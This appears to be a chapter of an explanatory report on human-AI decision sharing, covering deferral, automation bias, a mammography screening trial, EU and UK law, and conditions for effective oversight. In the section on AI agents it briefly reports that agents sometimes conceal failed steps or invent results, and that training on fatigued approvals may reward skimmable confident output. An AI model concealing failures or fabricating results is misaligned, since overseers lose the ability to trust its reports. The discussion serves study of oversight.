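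A network can learn this rule from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give it one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. The outputs add up to 1, and the network chooses the largest. For each past case, training tries to minimise

−log p(correct answer) − r × log p(defer)

where r is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution follows the deferral rule when reviews cost nothing. For a typical unsure file in the example, with officers who are 80% right, the network would give 0.37 to the likelier answer, 0.19 to the other and 0.44 to "defer". (These are 0.66, 0.34 and 0.80, each divided by 1.8.) Learning to answer and to defer together also lets a small network specialise, because it can stop trying to fit cases that the expert handles well.

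All of this requires records of both the officer's decision and the right decision, but not an explanation. A lender has no record of the right decision for the applicants it refused.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method mostly on simulated experts. In one test, the expert's answers were drawn at random from labels that real people had given to pictures of animals and vehicles. This expert was right 95.2% of the time. When the network could defer to the expert, it classified about half the pictures itself and the combined accuracy was 96.3%, so the main benefit was less work for the expert.

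Deferral can also produce less fair decisions than either the network or the expert would alone. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, a network wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The simulated expert had a gap of 3 points. When an older deferral method divided the tweets between them by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. A bank therefore has to check the combined decisions for each group of applicants, even if it has already checked the network and the officers separately.

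### When confidence is a poor guide

Deferral doesn't help much if the AI is as confident about its mistakes as about its correct answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence rules on 952 questions about general knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a few lay people 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

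People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules achieved very little of that possible gain. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration can't fix this, because it only changes what a given level of confidence means. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for other signals, such as the type of question. In one set of conversations, for example, people were better at noticing attempts to extract personal information, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links.

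The participants weren't experts, and experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

### How people respond to deferred cases

The calculation for the 200 unsure files assumes that an officer decides a deferred file as well as she would have without AI, but experiments suggest she may not.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all the photographs, but the accompanying messages varied. People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. This suggests that the bank could tell the officer that the network was unsure without showing its estimate.

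A similar message had a worse effect in a hospital task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure like those in their earlier study. The clinicians decided which, if any, of the three possible causes to treat. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the causes for which they withheld predictions from the second group.

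| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they missed | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance. Clinicians may have taken the deferral message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. They could also still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have distracted them from the deferred one.

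The clinicians still did far better than the AI would have done alone, because only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. But the researchers had used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and a real system would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, while the others missed 13 points more. Experience with these tools may help, though the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

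Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. A network's confidence tends to be lowest on cases that were rare in its training data, so it defers a disproportionate share of them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, of which about 3% showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs.

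Pesenti and colleagues tested how a lopsided mix affects people by having 226 volunteers sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Volunteers correctly recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They also recognised a smaller share of the galaxies that weren't smooth when those were the majority. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have doubted themselves and switched, often wrongly. Nobody had told them to expect a lopsided mix, and they got no feedback. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

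A ten-point drop in the officers' accuracy would reverse the result for the loan files. Officers who are right on 72% of the 200 deferred files add 12 correct decisions to the network's total, but at 62% they reduce it by 8. A bank should therefore measure its officers' accuracy on files that the network has deferred.

### Delegating parts of a case

A bank could have the network assess most of each file and refer particular points to an officer, rather than passing on whole files. The officer might check whether a payslip is genuine or whether a letter explains missed payments, and the network would use her answers to decide.

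Xu and colleagues tested two ways to divide decisions between people and GPT-5-mini, using the questions about which the model was least confident. In the first, the model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. In the second, a different group saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, with a short explanation of each, and chose their own answer.

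| Condition | Accuracy where the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who saw the AI's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People who answered subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The AI alone was right on 37.7% of these questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's answers led people to repeat its errors and that answering subtasks did not. On questions the AI alone got wrong, people who saw its suggestions adopted them 61% of the time and were then right only 22% of the time. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people working alone, so many of them would probably have been wrong anyway. It is clearer that the suggestions helped significantly only where the AI alone was right.

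Subtasks didn't produce this lopsided benefit, but they didn't improve accuracy either. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of a lopsided benefit to people answering without seeing the model's answers, but the interface they describe displayed those answers, so the reason is unclear.

The way the model split the questions caused much of the trouble. For a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The final answers to all 17 questions about deception were wrong. On the other 105 questions, the majority answer was right 36 times with subtasks, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the AI alone. These differences are too small to show a benefit, but they suggest that delegation might work when someone splits the task sensibly.

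A lender handles the same kind of decision thousands of times, so its staff could write the list of subtasks once and test it. The officer needs to understand each subtask, but she doesn't need an explanation of the network's estimate. But if the system combines the answers, as in this experiment, it also makes the decision. An officer who has confirmed that a payslip is genuine hasn't decided whether to grant the loan, and the bank shouldn't tell the applicant that she has.

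### Making people think first

An officer who makes the whole decision may still accept the network's estimate without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt this habit. With one, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. With another, they had to wait for the advice, and with a third, they saw it only if they requested it.

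The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals to make them healthier. Those who used the forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a bank that chose its software by asking officers what they liked might reject the versions that worked best.

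These designs target overreliance, but they can make people more likely to ignore good advice, as happened with the clinicians who answered first. Asking the officer for a first answer makes more sense when the officer judges better than the AI.

A system could decide case by case whether to show its advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a method by Ma and colleagues that estimates how likely the person is to be right on a case, using an approximation of how that person decides, and compares this estimate with the AI's confidence. If the person is more likely to be right, the system either shows only the explanation, without its recommendation, or waits for the person's own judgement before revealing the recommendation. Unlike deferral, which determines who decides a case, this method leaves every decision to the person and changes only what they see.

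Selective use also saves time. If thinking first adds four minutes per file, it adds about 67 hours across 1,000 files, but about 13 hours if the officer does it only for the 200 files on which they have an advantage. The bank would need a good estimate of each officer's accuracy on each kind of file, which deferral also requires.

Delaying the advice and asking for a first answer can both be done without an explanation. An officer can write down her own view and then see a risk estimate with no explanation. Ma and colleagues' first option does need an explanation, because that is all the person gets.

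### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that the system make no recommendation at all. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person considers the possible decisions, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A loan officer who suspects that an applicant will default could ask for the evidence for and against that view.

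One way to measure such evidence compares how common a fact is among people who defaulted and people who repaid:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, if the applicant will default) / P(fact, if she will repay) ]

A positive weight supports default and a negative one supports repayment. Suppose 30% of past defaulters had missed three payments before they applied, compared with 6% of those who repaid. The ratio is 5, so the missed payments are fairly strong evidence of default. If 10% of defaulters and 30% of those who repaid had held the same job for ten years, the ratio for a long-held job is 1/3, which supports repayment. The officer would see both facts and could check them in the file. An explanation of a refusal might leave out the long-held job, which is in the applicant's favour.

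Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a system based on this measure in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to miss out on correct advice, as one would expect from a system that doesn't recommend a choice.

Even when the AI leaves out its recommendation, the officer can calculate the chance of default from the evidence it shows and the overall default rate. If 20% of applicants default, the odds of default start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 5 and by 1/3 for the two facts gives odds of about 0.42 to 1, or a 29% chance of default, if the facts are independent among defaulters and among those who repay. An officer who weighs the evidence informally is trying to do this calculation in her head, and Meehl's evidence suggests that a formula would usually do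 it at least as well. Evaluative AI is more promising when she knows something that isn't in the file, because she can weigh it against the evidence on the screen.

The display has to give the options equal weight. Xu and colleagues found that the participants who saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, tended to fix on the first and discount the second even when it was right. A bank that always listed the evidence for default first might see a similar effect.

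Evaluative AI depends on explanations more than any other arrangement here does, because it gives the officer nothing else. The weights above come directly from past records, so an analyst can check them. If a lender instead derived the evidence from a deep network using feature attributions, the evidence would have all the faults of those methods, and the officer would have no recommendation to compare it with.

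### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A large trial in Swedish breast screening tested one way to divide decisions between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

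*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, on cancers that screening missed.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
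| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group.

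In the final results of a breast cancer screening trial, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, but it didn't show that the rate fell. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the results as "fewer missed cancer cases".

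Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Later screening would presumably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer earlier is valuable, but these figures can't show how many lives it saves. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial didn't evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness and had no data on ethnicity.

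Unlike in deferral, the AI never cleared a woman by itself. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the score determined only whether a second radiologist did too. Having fewer readers can't by itself increase cancer detection, so the improvement probably came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at examinations with high scores. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't separate their effects. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

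The single reader still has an important job. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of screening examinations, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. With either version, more than half of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer would have had only one reader. If low scores made that reader less careful, the system would lose much of its protection against the AI's mistakes.

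A hospital with more radiologists could use AI as an additional reader. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the conventional procedure. This arrangement keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI's, but two radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

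### Which arrangements need explanations

When a neural network marks an area on a mammogram, the radiologist can judge the tissue there for herself without knowing why the network marked it. A risk score doesn't need an explanation either, provided the hospital has checked how often cancer occurs at each score.

| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | Does it need an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
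| Deferral | The AI for some cases, a person for the rest | No |
| Delegated subtasks | Whoever combines the answers | No, but the subtasks must be clear |
| Thinking first | A person | No, unless the explanation replaces the advice |
| Evaluative AI | A person | Yes |
| Sorting, as in MASAI | A person | No |

Most of these arrangements can therefore work with a deep network that nobody can interpret, but they depend on records of which cases the person and the network each get right. Swedish researchers could collect such records because they followed up the women whose results were normal.

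In the deferral example, the network decides 800 files, and anyone it refuses still gets no reason. A bank could avoid this by letting the network approve loans but sending every likely refusal to an officer, who would have to find her own grounds for refusing. The officer would then see almost only likely refusals, and a similarly lopsided mix made Pesenti and colleagues' volunteers less accurate. The bank could mix in some files that the network would approve and tell officers roughly how many there are. This might reduce the problem and would also show whether the officers were still reading carefully.

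## What human oversight requires, and whether overseers can meet it

An officer who reviews a network's likely refusals exercises what lawmakers call human oversight. She can question the output, override it or have the system stopped. In Europe and Britain, her role in the decision also affects a refused applicant's rights, so a bank has legal as well as practical reasons to know whether she really decides.

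### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

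- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- override the output, or decide not to use the system, in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes.

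The duty about automation bias is unusual because laws rarely name a specific psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that it puts too much of the burden on providers, since the system's design and the setting where people use it both contribute to the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the officer's screen, but the bank decides how long she has to review each file. They also doubt that regulators can easily enforce a duty to raise awareness.

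Awareness of automation bias may not help overseers much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions don't prevent it, and that it affects both experts and beginners. The American clinicians who missed more treatments after an AI deferred to them had all confirmed beforehand that they understood the deferral was not a hint.

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The new dates depend on which annex of the Act covers the system. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices.

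| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14: systems that people can oversee | Providers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26: competent overseers | Deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 86: right to an explanation | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

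The same regulation weakened Article 4, which had required companies to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Many existing systems may escape the high-risk rules for longer. If a lender already uses a system before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. (The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives older dates for such systems, but the regulation itself prevails.)

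Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and the decision affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all of Annex III, and it applies when an officer made the decision with the system's help.

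The postponement didn't cover this article, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, so an applicant refused a loan this autumn can't be sure of having a right to an explanation.

### When a score is already the decision

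Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

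A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for a bank to argue that an officer's signature takes its loans outside Article 22. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led to refusal almost every time.

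The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain.

The judgment concerned a score from another company, but its reasoning poses a problem for any bank whose officers nearly always follow the network. European data protection authorities had already advised that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether a decision legally counts as automated therefore depends on what officers do, and the bank's records of how often they depart from the score become evidence. The Court didn't set a percentage above which a bank draws "strongly" on a score.

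### The procedure actually applied

People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much information this requires. The Court answered in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed their credit standing as too low.

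According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested telling them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A detailed account of every step is also not enough, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, because the information has to relate to the individual case. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

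The word "actually" brings this close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The Court didn't assess any particular method of explaining deep networks, but some look much more likely to meet it than others.

Feature attributions alone seem weak for oversight, because they can rank an applicant's data by score but don't reliably show how the network used it.

Counterfactuals fit the Court's suggestion better, but a letter that mentioned only income wouldn't tell the applicant which other data the network used. A lender with a deep network could give the applicant a full list of the inputs, the risk level above which it refuses loans, and the results of several reruns showing how much each main figure would have had to change for the loan to be approved. This would leave out most of the calculation, but the Court doesn't require every step.

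A language model's own account is riskier, because it may leave out whatever changed the recommendation. A lender that sends this account untested doesn't know whether it describes the procedure actually applied. The lender could let the model draft the letter, then test each stated reason by changing the corresponding fact in the file and rerunning the model. These tests would miss any reason the model left out, unless the lender also varied facts the letter doesn't mention.

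Full access to a network's workings wouldn't be enough to explain a decision, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. This is easier with a readable model, because the lender could state the model's whole procedure in a sentence or two and then insert the applicant's figures.

If an officer uses a network's output but makes up her own mind, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant may lose the GDPR's right to an account of the network's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it covers decisions that people take with the help of AI, but it requires less. A letter might satisfy it by explaining that the officer consulted a risk estimate and refused the loan because of three missed payments. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article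 86 to be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Companies may now take most significant decisions automatically, but only if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

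These rules apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", which is the test for a solely automated decision in the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Under the statute, companies must also consider how far profiling led to the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, and a credit score is a typical example.

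The ICO's consultation on its draft detailed guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The responses are meant to inform the final version, so details may change. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the draft as requiring human involvement that is active and not tokenistic. Systems that only apply a rule set by a person, such as a shop's refusal of certain types of payment card, fall outside the rules on automated decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A bank probably couldn't use that exemption for a fixed cut-off on a neural network's risk estimates, because no person set the rule that produces the estimates.

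Companies don't always recognise that they are automating decisions. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's main finding, that many employers who use automation in hiring probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the finding suggests that an employer's belief that its recruiters make the decisions is poor evidence that they do.

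### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these laws assume that a suitable person, given the right tools and powers, can oversee an AI system. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful", for instance by calling for explanations or warning about automation bias.

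Green objects that the evidence shows people mostly can't do what these policies expect. People defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and don't reliably do better when given an explanation. Worse, the policies can make it easier for governments to adopt systems they shouldn't use at all, because an agency can point to the official who has the last word instead of defending a flawed system on its merits.

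In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, when sentencing Eric Loomis. It allowed this provided that the score didn't determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about its limits. Those conditions protect defendants only if judges who have read the warnings can tell when a score is wrong, and the court didn't require evidence that they can.

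Green would move the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

Green's reading of the evidence is a little too pessimistic. When Campagner and colleagues re-examined seven clinical studies, clinicians improved on the AI in three of them. Since people can oversee AI effectively in some settings, Green's demand for evidence is more useful than a general conclusion that oversight fails. A bank could meet that demand because it has the files, the officers and the network, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires it to try.

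### Blame without control

Oversight rules can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who supervise automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

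One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the control room had no indicator showing whether the valve was actually open.

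A more recent accident fits the pattern less well. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

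A loan officer faces smaller risks but is in a similar position. If an ombudsman finds that the bank wrongly refused hundreds of people, the officer's signature will be on each refusal, but the files may not show that the bank expected her to sign one every two minutes. Article 26 helps in principle by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support, but in practice much depends on whether anyone takes support to include time to review each case.

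### Skill loss

Even an officer with enough time may become worse at the job. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, but they are still expected to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had begun using it regularly. The centres had introduced the software, which marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, at the end of 2021. The researchers measured how often 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during an examination.

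| Period | AI used in the examination | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, experienced doctors lost a fifth of their detection rate in a few months.

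There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop in detection. The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The number of the centres' examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, but the last row of the table shows that they found fewer with AI than they had before it was introduced. Either the software made up for only part of the lost skill, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection in both groups.

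The design also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced attention. A doctor used to having AI highlight growths may search less actively when it is off. Attention might recover within days if the AI were removed, while a lost skill would need practice. In the meantime, the effect on a patient examined without AI is the same in either case.

A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, and test both groups without AI at intervals during that year. A bank could do something similar with its loan officers at little cost, because it could test them on old loan files, which can be reviewed at any time.

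### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents make oversight harder because overseers have much more to check. A lending agent might fetch bank records, email an employer, ask the applicant for a missing payslip and draft the refusal, pausing at some steps for an officer's approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents are badly suited to the people meant to supervise them.

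The officer in this example has to approve individual steps while keeping track of the whole plan, and the agent produces reasoning, messages and actions faster than she can read them. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying attention. They also report that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An officer who reads only the agent's final summary takes a similar risk, since agents sometimes conceal that a step failed or invent a result for it.

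If the officer handles 20 files in a seven-hour day and the agent asks for 15 approvals per file, she has at most 84 seconds for each approval. If the agent needs approval only for refusals and messages to outsiders, perhaps three times per file, she has up to seven minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting approvals in this way. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, so that the person can review related actions together, and using software for any check that doesn't need judgement.

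Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired overseers approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing that way, which makes careful review even less likely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The loop is plausible but still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to look for it but don't present evidence that it has occurred.

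Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is mostly indirect and includes studies of people who used AI to write or learn, measurements of brain activity during essay writing, and programmers' accounts of their own boredom. It concerns using AI more than supervising agents, and none of it follows overseers over time to see whether they catch fewer errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who work with agents, notes that research on oversight is largely controlled studies of artificial tasks and conceptual arguments. Researchers have only started to observe what overseers do at work.

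One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but they give adaptation too little weight. The players in the trivia tournaments improved quickly, though they got feedback that an officer approving an agent's emails does not get.

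Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals would improve these tools. But an explanation helps only if the overseer reads it, and a better display does not give her more time when her schedule leaves her 84 seconds.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

The failures above have recognisable causes. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information from outside the system they were supervising. The officer with 300 approvals a day lacks time, and an officer who never hears what became of her applicants can't learn from her decisions. A bank that wants its officers to catch mistakes needs to provide at least five things, each of which it can measure.

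| Condition | What it means for the loan officer | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can change the result without being penalised for it | How many of her overrides managers reverse, and whether officers who override more get worse appraisals |
| Time | She can read the file before she has to decide | Review time per file, and whether it rises for complicated files |
| Competence | She could judge the application without the network | Her accuracy on a sample of files without AI, repeated every few months |
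| Independent information | She knows or can find out things the network doesn't know | The share of her overrides that rest on such a fact, and how often she and the network make the same mistake |
| Feedback | She finds out whether she was right | The share of her decisions whose outcome she learns, and how long it takes |

The AI Act explicitly mentions authority and competence, and its term "necessary support" might cover time. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions independent information or feedback, though the experiments suggest that both matter a great deal.

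Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, add motivation as a requirement. An overseer shouldn't benefit personally from approving the AI's output, and her employer shouldn't reward her for speed alone. If the bank pays a bonus based on the number of files completed, she earns less by reading carefully.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that she catches errors, so the bank also needs to test whether she does. How often she overrides the network is ambiguous evidence. An officer who overrides 2% of recommendations may be approving the rest without reading them, or the network may be wrong 2% of the time and she may be catching every mistake. If her rate falls over a year, she may have become complacent or the network may have improved.

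Testing overseers on cases with known answers removes the ambiguity. Airport security has long done this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then gives the screener feedback by revealing that the image was artificial. A bank could add to an officer's cases some closed files in which the recommendation is known to be wrong, for example because the system misread a payslip. It should also include recommendations known to be correct, or an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

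The test gives two rates. Let c be the share of wrong recommendations that she overturns and f the share of right ones that she overturns. If the network is wrong in a share e of real cases, her review changes the share of correct decisions by

e × c − (1 − e) × f

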